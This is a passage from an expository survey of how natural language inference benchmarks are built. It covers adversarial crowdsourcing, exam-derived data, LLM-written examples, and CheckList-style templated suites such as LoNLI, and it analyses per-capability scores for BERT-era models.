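Parrish and colleagues tried to correct the data while workers were still writing them. Each of three groups of 30 to 37 workers wrote about 3,500 examples a week for five weeks, using sentences from *Slate*. The first group, the baseline, followed MNLI-style instructions throughout. For the second group, five researchers with graduate training in linguistics studied each week's examples and changed the next week's instructions. They banned the words most closely tied to each label, such as "some" and "people" in entailments and "never" and "not" in contradictions. They also offered bonuses of 5 or 10 cents for optional challenges. The third group had the same rules and bonuses, plus a chatroom where workers could talk to the linguists.

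Of the 12 challenges, several concerned wording, such as reusing no content words from the premise. Others come close to the capabilities an evaluator would want to score:

| Challenge | Taken up, no chatroom | Taken up, with chatroom |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym | 40% | 25% |
| Temporal reasoning | 34% | 10% |
| Background knowledge | 33% | 16% |
| Broader or narrower term | 23% | 24% |

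Given a new line of instructions and a small bonus, workers wrote examples of temporal reasoning. The workers who validated these examples also marked whether they met the challenge, which amounts to a reasoning label. This is probably the closest that crowdsourcing has come to collecting examples of a chosen kind of reasoning on demand.

But the yield was low. If each challenge came up equally often and for all three labels, workers in each group had about 1,170 chances to write a temporal example, and would have taken about 400 of them without the chatroom and 120 with it. Workers validated only one example in seven, so a test set would contain roughly 57 temporal pairs from the first group and 17 from the second, with margins of error of about 10 and 19 points. Parrish and colleagues think higher bonuses would have raised participation.

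Solving the examples also doesn't always require the reasoning that the challenge is named for. In one temporal pair that passed validation, the premise is "John Kasich dropped his presidential bid" and the hypothesis is that, according to some people, he had dropped it earlier. A model can label this pair as entailment from the shared words without working out the order of events.

The linguists reduced the artifacts. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all groups as the training data grew, but it rose less in the two groups with linguists, and RoBERTa scored about 5 points lower on validated examples from those groups than on validated examples from the baseline. Models trained on the linguist-guided data also did better on some of the HANS items where word matching gives the wrong answer, but no better on MNLI or Adversarial NLI. Agreement between annotators fell slightly. Including the linguists'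 time, an example cost about 38 cents in the baseline, 50 cents with linguists, and 60 cents with linguists and a chatroom. The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data.

### Writing against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had workers write examples that a current model would get wrong. A worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it chose a wrong label, the worker explained why the model might have failed, and two other people checked the label. A third person broke ties, and Nie and colleagues discarded pairs that still had no agreed label.

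They did this in three rounds. The first used BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, and the next two used sets of RoBERTa models trained on the data collected so far. In all, they gathered about 163,000 training examples and 3,200 each for development and testing. The development and test sets contain only verified model errors, whereas the training set also includes examples the model got right.

As the models improved, workers found it harder to fool them. Verified model errors made up 18% of examples in the first round but under 9% in the third, and the average time per verified error rose from just over three minutes to nearly five. This is still a fairly quick way to add difficulty, and Nie and colleagues note that they can always collect another round if models master the existing ones. But it doesn't let researchers add a particular kind of reasoning, because workers write whatever fools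 the current model, and the mixture of reasoning shifts from round to round.

The workers' explanations can partly substitute for reasoning labels. In one example, the passage reports that a Mexican journalist was assassinated, and the hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste" to him. The worker guessed that the model did not know the phrase. *LiTEx* found that annotators sort explanations by type much more reliably than they sort pairs without explanations, so the workers' explanations could be useful. But they describe why workers thought a model failed, which may differ from the reasoning a person needs to answer correctly.

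### The objection to adversarial data

Tarunesh and colleagues object that Adversarial NLI is "model-aware", has no explicit information about capabilities, and doesn't address the failures of strong models on simple examples. A test made of one model's errors contains few examples of any skill that model has already mastered, and those few will be atypical.

Bowman and Dahl add that such a test favors models that are different as well as models that are better. Suppose two models each get 80% of ordinary pairs right and their errors are unrelated. On a test built only from the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 80%. Something like this happened in the third round of Adversarial NLI. The RoBERTa models that annotators were trying to fool scored 20%, while BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 33%, even though RoBERTa scored 91% on MNLI and BERT 86%.

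Scoring each capability separately would have the same fault. If the attacked model failed on 2% of negation pairs and 40% of arithmetic pairs, it would score 0% on both in a test built from its errors. Another model's scores would show how much its errors overlapped with the attacked model's, not how well it handled negation or arithmetic in general.

Nie and colleagues reply that the method does not depend on any particular model, since researchers can put a varied set of models in the loop. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of model matters. They fine-tuned 18 models on SNLI and MNLI and scored them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, so the examples were hard for models in general, but RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model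 that workers had attacked, scored well below chance. Stronger models still tended to do better. Only two of the 18 were of a kind that workers had attacked, so the evidence is limited.

Phang and colleagues tested a related method, in which an algorithm repeatedly removes existing examples that are easy for a chosen model. Most of their models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed considerably depending on which model was used for filtering, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used its own pretrained network. The filter tended to keep pairs on which the five original annotators had disagreed, so part of the added difficulty probably came from doubtful labels. Adversarial NLI has less of this problem, since an expert flagged only 3% to 4% of the pairs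 in each round as ambiguous or debatable.

The reply partly succeeds. Adversarial examples are hard for models in general, and a mixture of models would make them fairer. Experts have since tagged the development set by reasoning type, though with modest agreement. But a test made only of model errors lacks simple cases, and more rounds or more models can't fix that. Evaluators can run an ordinary test alongside it, and Bowman and Dahl think occasional adversarial competitions could usefully accompany a conventional benchmark. The simple cases for each capability would still have to come from somewhere else.

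### Twenty rounds instead of three

Adversarial data may be more useful for training than for testing if collection goes on long enough. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected data over 20 rounds. They kept the problem small on purpose, with ten paragraphs from old books as premises and only two labels, entailment or not. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed checking.

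To compare the results, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test examples without a model in the loop, and Wallace and colleagues dropped 21 that crowd workers found unclear. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data collected against a changing model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

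The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but adding ordinary data was no longer helping much, so buying twice as many ordinary examples would probably not have closed the gap. The advantage also held for ALBERT, a model that no worker had written examples against, which scored 85.8% after training on the changing-opponent data and 83.1% after training on ordinary data.

This partly answers the worry that adversarial data fit only the model that was attacked. It is less useful to evaluators who want a score for each capability. The gains did not extend to HANS or MNLI, where all the models did about equally well. The adversarial hypotheses also still leaked labels. A hypothesis-only classifier scored about 70% on them, compared with 75% on the ordinary ones and roughly 55% for always choosing the more common label. The clearest comparison came from examples that researchers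 wrote by hand.

### Borrowing from exams

Experts can write examples to test a chosen kind of reasoning, but their time is expensive. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Inference in Context*, avoided most of that cost by building their dataset, ConTRoL, from online practice tests for police recruits, medical school applicants and job candidates. The tests ask whether a statement is true, false or impossible to tell from a passage, and these answers match the three NLI labels. ConTRoL has 8,325 pairs, and its passages average 452 words.

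Liu, Cui and colleagues sorted the 804 test pairs by hand into five types and scored models on each:

| Type of reasoning | Share of test pairs | BERT | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following references to the same thing | 26.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Applying a set of rules or constraints | 12.8% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| Time and arithmetic | 12.4% | 56.4% | 57.3% |
| Combining information across paragraphs | 32.6% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
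| Verbal logic | 36.2% | 40.8% | 43.2% |

SNLI and MNLI cannot provide this sort of result as released, and the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance. The cause of the gap is less clear. BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time, and the multi-paragraph passages average 757 words, so it did not receive much of the text it was supposed to combine. The shares add up to 120%, so some pairs count towards more than one type. The time and arithmetic row is based on only about 100 pairs.

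Expert writing doesn't guarantee correct labels either. In the example that introduces the dataset, there are ten new television shows: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news-magazine shows. Seven survive, including all five sitcoms. One hypothesis is that at least one drama was cancelled, which follows, since only two of the other five shows survived. Another is that no drama survived. The dataset labels this a contradiction, but it should be neutral, because the other two survivors could both be news-magazine shows.

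Artifacts are weaker in ConTRoL than in SNLI but still present. Hypothesis-only models scored from 36% to 44%. Liu, Cui and colleagues conclude that the dataset has no significant annotation bias, but the model that scored 44% from the hypothesis alone reached only 50% when it was also given the passage. Extending ConTRoL to cover a missing skill would mean finding another exam that tests it, or paying experts to write one.

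### Language models as the writers

A language model is much cheaper than an expert and can take instructions about what kind of reasoning to use. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether models avoid crowd workers' writing habits. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received and a third of SNLI's training premises, and obtained about 134,000 training pairs from each model. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

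The hypotheses written by language models gave away their labels far more than human ones did. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 72% on SNLI, 86% on Mistral's version, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total. The models also took the same shortcuts as SNLI's workers. A classifier trained on SNLI's human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on SNLI's own. Some of the telltale words, such as "couch", came from the instructions.

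These models are several generations old, so we can't infer much from the percentages about what a current model would write. But better models won't necessarily leak less, since GPT-4 had the most accurate labels of the three and the worst leak. The leaks probably occur because one model writes the whole dataset, so no one else's habits can offset its own, as would happen with a single hired worker.

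Researchers could get a thousand pairs about time from a current model within minutes, which would save most of the work of writing them. They would still have to check that each pair requires reasoning about time and has the right label. They would also have to make sure that no phrase appears mostly with one label, which is difficult when the writer is free to choose the words.

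## How a templated test suite is built

Test writers can control the wording by planning each example around one kind of inference. Linguists built FraCaS this way, and its 346 problems look much more like a capability test than SNLI's do. Later suites keep this approach and use templates to produce more examples.

### What FraCaS had and what it lacked

Each FraCaS problem has one or more premises and, with a few exceptions, a question that calls for yes, no or "don't know". MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, turned the questions into hypotheses so that NLI systems could use them, and counted the problems on each topic. The last column gives the margin of error for a model whose true accuracy is 80%:

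| Topic | Problems | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("some", "no", "most") | 80 | 9 points |
| Time | 75 | 9 points |
| Ellipsis (words left out) | 55 | 11 points |
| Plurals | 33 | 14 points |
| Comparatives | 31 | 14 points |
| Anaphora (pronouns and the like) | 28 | 15 points |
| Adjectives | 23 | 16 points |
| Attitudes ("knew that", "saw") | 13 | 22 points |
| Verbs | 8 | 28 points |

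Many problems come in contrasting sets. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey", but "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", because a delegate may have finished late. Both hypotheses drop the same two words, so a model that has learned to label shortened sentences as entailed will get the second one wrong. The linguists also added short explanations to some answers, and these describe the reasoning more specifically than the topic headings do.

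Besides being small, the suite has only 31 problems whose answer is a plain "no", and a program that always answers yes gets about half of the problems right. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues point out in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection* that most of the inferences are logical and that linguists made up the sentences. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues wanted a successor that also covered what speakers suggest without saying, and that drew on real text and dialogue.

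They also gave 15 of the problems to 46 people, mostly university employees in Gothenburg, to check whether others shared the linguists' judgments. The participants largely agreed with FraCaS where its answer was yes or no. Their answers varied most on problems with the answer "don't know", where some said yes, possibly because they drew on background knowledge. The sample of 15 hand-picked problems is small, but the result suggests that even expert-written pairs need checking by other readers.

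### CheckList's grid of tests

A template turns one example into a pattern with slots. The FraCaS problem about delegates would become "No {PERSON} finished the {TASK} on time" as the premise and "No {PERSON} finished the {TASK}" as the hypothesis. The answer is neutral whichever words fill the slots, so 30 words for people and 20 for tasks would give 600 examples that nobody would have to label one by one.

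Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList around this idea. An evaluator draws up a grid with capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns, then tries to write at least one test for each cell. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, but it is also easy to apply to NLI.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the 600 about delegates. It shows whether a model can handle the most basic cases of a skill.

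An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. For NLI, the evaluator could replace "Mary" with "Fatima" in both sentences, or swap two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error.

A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "in the rain" to the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" should not raise the model's probability of entailment, because any premise that entails the longer sentence also entails the shorter one.

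Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions with each other, so an evaluator can run them on ordinary unlabelled text. But a model that answers "neutral" to everything passes every invariance test, so capability scores have to come mainly from minimum functionality tests.

Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment results show why such simple tests are worth running. BERT correctly judged 91.5% of the ordinary validation sentences containing negation, but it failed on 74% of templated sentences that put neutral words between the negation and the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

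### Does the method help people find faults?

To see whether CheckList helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some experience in language processing two hours to test a BERT model that spots duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template software. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests. These are the averages per person:

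| | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the extra faults people found. Templates added less than one fault per person, well within the variation between people, but they multiplied the examples per test by about 40. The list may therefore matter more than the templates to a developer looking for bugs. The extra examples matter a good deal for measuring each capability, because five examples are barely enough to distinguish a model that is right half the time from one that is nearly always right.

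Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service, which already had its own benchmarks for negation and other features. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

### Choosing LoNLI's 17 capabilities

LoNLI applies the CheckList method to NLI. Tarunesh and colleagues first looked for a list of capabilities with as little overlap as possible that covered what public NLI datasets contain and could be extended. They rejected several existing lists for mixing different levels of description. One, for example, put "named entities" beside "temporal" and "negation", although a named entity is a kind of word and the other two are kinds of reasoning.

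They chose the taxonomy from *TaxiNLI* and put back numerical reasoning, which its annotators had left unused. They also added a pragmatic group with two capabilities, presupposition and implicature. Presupposition covers what a sentence takes for granted and includes TaxiNLI's factivity category. Implicature covers what a speaker suggests without stating it. A speaker who says "Some of the banknotes are crimson" suggests that not all of them are.

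| Group | Capabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | lexical, syntactic | "Hugh is a lecturer and Nancy is too" entails "Nancy is a lecturer" |
| Logical connectives | negation, boolean, quantifier, conditional, comparative | "None of the clips are brown" contradicts "Some of the clips are brown" |
| Deduction | relational, spatial, temporal, causal, coreference | "Mike has a pencil. It is crimson" entails "The pencil is crimson" |
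| Mathematical | numerical | "Dorothy, Katie and Rose are the only children of Stephen" entails "Stephen has exactly 3 children" |
| Knowledge | taxonomic, world | "Patrick lives in Lahore" entails "Patrick lives in Pakistan" |
| Pragmatic | presupposition, implicature | "William's wife is tactful" entails "William has a wife" |

### Phenomena, templates and word lists

Next, Tarunesh and colleagues listed the phenomena that belong to each capability. For spatial reasoning, these were relative position (above, below, left, right), compass direction, and distance.

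They then wrote several templates for each phenomenon, most of them logical variants of one another. They changed the number of people or things in the premise, reordered its sentences, or wrote a number as a word instead of a figure. Such variants help to diagnose a failure. If a model handles "before" and "after" but fails when the same template uses "earlier than" and "later than", it is more likely to have trouble with the wording than with the order of events.

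The words for the slots came from CheckList's built-in lists, which include first names, cities and countries, and from added lists, such as professions and adjectives with their comparative and superlative forms. A program drew 1,000 examples from each of the 363 templates, giving 363,000 in all. Some slots have to depend on each other. In a template that compares distances, for example, the program must keep track of which of the two numbers is smaller to assign the label.

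One of the three researchers wrote the templates and the other two checked the examples. Two independent annotators also labeled five random examples from each template, 1,815 in total, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.70 for SNLI.

That kappa doesn't measure agreement on the reasoning labels. The annotators didn't judge whether a pair tested spatial or numerical reasoning, because the researchers had decided this when they wrote the template. The figure therefore isn't comparable to TaxiNLI's kappa of 0.226, which measures agreement on the kind of reasoning. LoNLI avoided that disagreement by choosing the capability first and writing templates to test it, instead of labelling existing sentences. Two experts who sorted the 363 finished templates independently might still disagree about some of them, though probably much less often than about MNLI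 pairs, because the templated sentences are short and each has an obvious purpose.

### One template and its partners

One of LoNLI's boolean templates has the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {CTRY1} and {CTRY2} respectively", the hypothesis "{NAME1} is from {CTRY1}" and the label entailment. If the program fills the slots with Mary, David, Canada and Australia, the premise becomes "Mary and David are from Canada and Australia respectively" and the hypothesis becomes "Mary is from Canada".

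The contradiction partner keeps the premise and puts {CTRY2} in the hypothesis, which becomes "Mary is from Australia". Two more templates add "not", giving four hypotheses for one premise:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| Mary is from Canada | entailment |
| Mary is from Australia | contradiction |
| Mary is not from Australia | entailment |
| Mary is not from Canada | contradiction |

None of the shortcuts that work on SNLI and MNLI help here. "Not" appears once with each label, and so does each country with and without "not", so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than 50%. A rule that answers contradiction for "not" and entailment otherwise gets the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong. Every hypothesis takes both its name and its country from the premise, so a rule based on shared words also scores 50%. To do better, a model has to match the order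 of the names to the order of the countries.

With 100 names and 50 countries, this template could produce 100 × 99 × 50 × 49 examples, or about 24 million. The program keeps 1,000 of them.

Word lists can balance social biases in much the same way. Another LoNLI premise introduces a man and a woman and gives each person's job. If the program draws both jobs at random from one list, each job goes to men and women about equally often. A paired template swaps the jobs in the hypothesis and changes the label to contradiction. A model that assumes ministers are men will then be right only about half the time.

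Tarunesh and colleagues counted common words and keywords in the suite and found that most appeared about equally often in entailment and contradiction examples. Neutral examples are much rarer because they are hard to generate automatically. A simple swap produces most of the false statements about Mary's country, but a neutral example needs a premise that leaves something open. For instance, "Among Albert, Larry and Susan the wealthiest is Larry" does not settle whether Susan is wealthier than Albert. If a capability has almost no neutral examples, a model that guesses only between entailment and contradiction will score about 50% on it, instead of the third it would get by guessing among all three labels.

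### The cost of 363 templates

LoNLI's 363 templates took close to 40 hours to write, or about 6.6 minutes per template and less than half a second per example. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual rate at five to seven templates an hour, at which LoNLI would have taken 52 to 73 hours. LoNLI's many variants probably explain part of the difference, since adding "not" to a finished template takes hardly any time.

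The 40 hours leave out a lot of work. Joshi and colleagues had already developed the taxonomy, and Ribeiro and colleagues had written the software and many of the word lists. The two annotators made 3,630 judgments in total. At the 45 seconds that Bowman and Dahl assume for labelling an NLI pair, these would take about 45 hours, more than writing the templates, though such short sentences probably go faster. The 40 hours also don't include the writer's training. Someone who had never thought about quantifiers would need much longer than seven minutes to find a good test of them.

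Even with these omissions, adding a capability is cheap. LoNLI has about 21 templates per capability, which would take 2.3 hours to write at the same pace. Having two people label five examples from each template would take another 2.6 hours. At $40 an hour, the rate Parrish and colleagues used for a linguist, the total is about $200. Finding 250 examples of reasoning about time or quantity in new MNLI-style data would cost at least $3,300 in sorting alone.

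Tarunesh and colleagues released the suite as 363 files, each named after its capability, along with the templates, the word lists and the program that generates the examples. A researcher can add a capability by writing a new template and running the program to get another file, without changing the existing ones.

### Whether the result meets the six conditions

Of the six conditions for an informative capability score, LoNLI most clearly meets the ones that SNLI and MNLI fail worst. Every example has a reasoning label in its file name, and researchers can feasibly extend the suite.

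A thousand examples are enough to measure accuracy on one template, with a margin of about 2.5 points at 80%. But the examples differ only in details such as names and numbers, so they give little evidence of how a model would handle another way of expressing the same idea. If a model either passes or fails each template as a whole, a score of 80% on a capability with 21 templates has a margin of about 17 points, and that assumes the templates are a fair sample of the capability, which nobody can guarantee. Some capabilities have far fewer templates. Tarunesh and colleagues wrote only three for relational reasoning, because most of the logical templates already test it indirectly.

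The templates isolate capabilities much better than MNLI does, but not completely. Most of the implicature templates also require another capability, such as handling quantifiers or numbers, and the distance templates also require comparing numbers. The suite has separate templates for number comparison, so an evaluator can tell that skill apart from reasoning about distance. Tarunesh and colleagues also deliberately combined capabilities in some templates to make them harder, and an evaluator should score these separately.

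Balancing the word lists removes the best-known clues to the label, but not those that nobody thought to balance. Annotators also agreed on most labels, with a kappa of 0.81. Implicature is the main exception. In one example, the premise is that toothpaste and eyeliner are on the table and Jane asked for the eyeliner, and the hypothesis is that she did not ask for the toothpaste. The annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, because the answer depends on whether the reader assumes Jane mentioned everything she wanted.

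### Reasoning that resisted templates

Tarunesh and colleagues dropped some phenomena they could not turn into templates and looked for outside resources to help with others. The suite is therefore skewed towards reasoning that follows regular patterns.

Paraphrase was difficult because most pairs in existing paraphrase collections do not strictly entail each other. Many also change individual words, so using them would test lexical and syntactic understanding together.

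Causal reasoning was even harder to template, because it usually depends on knowledge of what tends to happen, and filling a template with arbitrary events mostly produces nonsense. Tarunesh and colleagues used pairs of verbs that describe one event from two sides. For example, "Fiona taught mathematics to Ruth" entails "Ruth learnt mathematics from Fiona". These labels are reliable, but a model can get them right by associating "teach" with "learn", without inferring that one event caused another. A high causal score on LoNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about causes, such as why a bridge collapsed. Tarunesh and colleagues suggest drawing causes and effects from large databases of everyday knowledge, such as ConceptNet and ATOMIC.

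Implicatures that depend on the situation did not fit templates either. "Some of the cars are green" suggests "not all" in most conversations, so a template can capture it. But "I have to get up early" is a refusal only if somebody has just proposed something like a late film, and means something else in reply to a question about work. A template can change which film was proposed, but its slots cannot vary the conversation that gives the reply its meaning.

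World knowledge was easy to write templates for, but there is far too much of it to cover. LoNLI tests it with cities and the countries they belong to, so its world knowledge score measures basic geography.

### Language models as template writers

A language model could supply the variety that a single template writer lacks. CheckList already used one in a small way. When a tester typed "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa suggested "enjoyed", "loved", "regret" and other verbs, which the tester sorted into lists.

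Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *TestAug*, had GPT-3 write whole examples. For NLI, they showed it three LoNLI pairs at a time and asked for more with the same relationship. Some results were wrong, such as an "entailment" from "Joe isn't at the party" to "Joe is at the party", so they looked for ways to filter out invalid examples. They got 4,976 new sentences from 150 starting ones. The new examples had nearly twice as many distinct grammatical patterns as an equal number of templated examples.

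The method worked best where templates were already easy to write. More than 90% of GPT-3's examples were valid for vocabulary, syntax, presupposition and world knowledge, and 83% for conditionals. Yang and colleagues left out the capabilities for which fewer than 80% were valid, and they report that GPT-3 struggled with logic and mathematics. They also turned GPT-3's sentences back into templates wherever a word from the original slot reappeared, but only for sentiment and paraphrase, not for NLI. They claim to save at least 98% of the manual effort, based on a count of the new sentiment and paraphrase templates, some of which differ by only a word or two. A current model would surely write more valid examples than GPT-3, including logical ones.

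Newer tools have a model do part of this work. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a model proposes tests meant to expose bugs, and people guide it with feedback. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), a person writes the template and a model fills the slots. A slot can hold a description, such as "slightly negative attribute of employee", instead of a fixed list.

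*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) started with model failures instead. It had Llama 2 write 100,000 sentences and selected the 10,000 on which Llama 2 and the model under test disagreed most. People then looked for patterns in these and wrote templates from them. One template was "I thought this {NOUN} was {NEG ADJ}. But I was wrong", and a sentiment model failed on 3,731 of the 4,814 sentences it produced. This method finds faults efficiently, but as a basis for capability scores it has the same weakness as Adversarial NLI, because the templates come from the errors of particular models.

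Xing and colleagues automated nearly every step, again for sentiment and for judging whether sentences have similar meanings, not for NLI. A large model writes the templates and word lists, and five smaller models check the labels by vote. If all five agree with a label, the program discards the example as too easy. If only a majority agrees, it keeps the example, and otherwise a large model rewrites it. The average failure rate on sentiment was 31%, compared with 16% for CheckList's own tests.

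Part of that increase comes from the procedure, because discarding every example that five models get right is bound to raise the failure rate. Two of the four sentiment models that Xing and colleagues tested were also among the five voters. The vote is also a poor check on labels, because if most of the voting models share a shortcut, they will reject correct labels on the examples that would expose the shortcut.

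Another approach is to have a program work out the answer and leave only the wording to a language model. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) combines hundreds of templates with a language model that phrases problems mixing logic and arithmetic in natural sentences. *LPDS* (2026) describes "symbolic" templates, which encode a problem's logical structure as well as its wording. In one, a person peels a certain number of vegetables per minute and cooks a certain number in a given time, and the program can calculate the answer for any numbers. This approach suits numerical, temporal and spatial reasoning, where a formula gives the label. It would do little for causal reasoning or for implicatures that depend on the conversation, because nobody has a formula for those.

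## What templated tests find in models

Tarunesh and colleagues ran their suite on five models, all versions of networks released between 2018 and 2020. The scores do not describe any current system, but they show what a score for each capability can reveal that MNLI accuracy cannot, and how such a score can mislead.

All five models had learned the task from MNLI. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, and DeBERTa is a later design that led the GLUE leaderboard at the time. One copy of RoBERTa had also trained on SNLI, Adversarial NLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

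| Model | MNLI test | Templated suite |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 59.4% |
| RoBERTa | 90.2% | 68.2% |
| DeBERTa | about 91% | 69.9% |
| RoBERTa, extra training data | 91.0% | 71.1% |

Every model lost about 20 points or more on the templated sentences, although they are shorter and plainer than most of MNLI's. For example, "Ann or Barbara is optimistic" leaves open whether Ann is optimistic, so the correct label is neutral, but BERT and RoBERTa each labeled fewer than 2% of such pairs neutral. Training on adversarial examples, which workers had written to be hard, added only about 3 points.

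LoNLI has 363 templates, but these averages almost certainly come from an earlier version with 194. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) reports identical averages for that version. Its scores for the separate capabilities, weighted by the number of examples, also average 59.4% for BERT and 68.2% for RoBERTa. The averages for the full suite may differ somewhat.

### The profile by capability

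These are the scores on the 194-template version, from RoBERTa's best capability to its worst:

| Capability | Templates | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 8 | 96% | 100% |
| Presupposition | 17 | 93% | 99% |
| Causal | 6 | 70% | 93% |
| Lexical | 9 | 83% | 90% |
| Conditional | 2 | 52% | 82% |
| Relational | 3 | 71% | 79% |
| Coreference | 8 | 59% | 74% |
| Boolean | 27 | 64% | 70% |
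| Comparative | 22 | 64% | 68% |
| Taxonomic | 6 | 49% | 68% |
| World knowledge | 5 | 37% | 68% |
| Negation | 7 | 67% | 67% |
| Quantifier | 12 | 45% | 67% |
| Temporal | 24 | 47% | 61% |
| Numerical | 12 | 31% | 53% |
| Spatial | 8 | 53% | 36% |
| Implicature | 19 | 30% | 35% |

RoBERTa's 90% score on MNLI gives no indication that the model handled ellipsis perfectly but got barely a third of the spatial pairs right. Capability-wise analysis is meant to uncover such differences. The table also shows that BERT and RoBERTa differ most on world knowledge, conditionals, causal verbs, quantifiers and numbers, and not on negation.

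The ranking in the middle of the table is much less certain than one would expect from 184,000 examples. RoBERTa scored between 20% and 80% on only 28 of the 194 templates, so it mostly either passed or failed a template as a whole. Precision therefore depends more on the number of templates than on the number of examples. On that basis, RoBERTa's 36% on eight spatial templates has a margin of error of about 33 points, and its 61% on 24 temporal templates has a margin of about 20. RoBERTa was clearly better at presupposition than at implicature, but it is unclear whether it was worse than BERT at spatial reasoning.

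Some templates also test less than the name of the capability suggests. The 93% for causal reasoning covers pairs of verbs such as "teach" and "learn". In the spatial group, both models failed when someone facing east turned round and the hypothesis gave the new direction. RoBERTa probably answered neutral nearly every time, since it labelled almost none of the entailments or contradictions correctly.

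Implicature has a different problem because the right answer depends on how "some" is read. The suite pairs "Some of the balls are purple" with "All of the balls are purple" twice. The pair is labelled contradiction in the implicature templates, because "some" suggests "not all", and neutral in the quantifier templates, because in logic "some" is compatible with "all". BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa answered contradiction every time, so they scored 100% on the implicature template and 0% on the quantifier template.

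When silverware and a plate lay on the table and Barbara asked for the plate, however, RoBERTa took the strict reading and labeled the claim that she also asked for the silverware as neutral in 99.8% of cases. Its 35% score on implicature partly reflects which reading it happened to adopt for each template.

### Averages that hide a fixed guess

Most capabilities include templates whose answers are opposites, and averaging over them can give a respectable score to a model that has no grasp of the inference at all. The clearest case is the set of four hypotheses about a premise such as "Mary and David are from Canada and Australia respectively":

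| Hypothesis | Right label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is from Canada | entailment | 57.1% | 59.2% | 100% |
| Mary is from Australia | contradiction | 46.0% | 39.3% | 49.5% |
| Mary is not from Australia | entailment | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mary is not from Canada | contradiction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the hypothesis contained "not", all three models got every contradiction right and every entailment wrong. The simplest explanation is that they answered contradiction whenever "not" appeared, a pattern they could have learned from MNLI. The countries made no difference to their answers, but an evaluator who saw only their 50% average over the two templates might conclude that they could work out the country about half the time and needed a little more training.

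Adding a model's accuracies on the entailment and contradiction templates can separate a fixed guess from a partial skill. If the model's answers do not depend on which country goes with which person, it will answer entailment in the same share x of cases on both templates, and contradiction in the same share y. Its accuracies on the two templates are then x and y, which cannot add up to more than 100% because each example gets only one answer. So if the sum is clearly more than 100%, the model must be using the facts in the premise.

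For the hypotheses with "not", the sum is exactly 100% for each model. Without "not", it is 103% for BERT and 98.5% for DistilBERT, both within the range that chance would produce with 1,000 examples per template. RoBERTa reaches 149.5%, so it matched names to countries some of the time but leaned strongly towards entailment.

The same sum can be worked out for other pairs of templates:

| What the pair tests | BERT, entailment | BERT, contradiction | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, contradiction |
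|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who "he" and "she" are | 100% | 5% | 98% | 93% |
| Order of two events | 50% | 64% | 89% | 96% |
| Verbs such as "lend" and "borrow" | 85% | 24% | 89% | 72% |
| Which of two cities is nearer | 100% | 1% | 89% | 50% |
| Born "before" or "after" | 3% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
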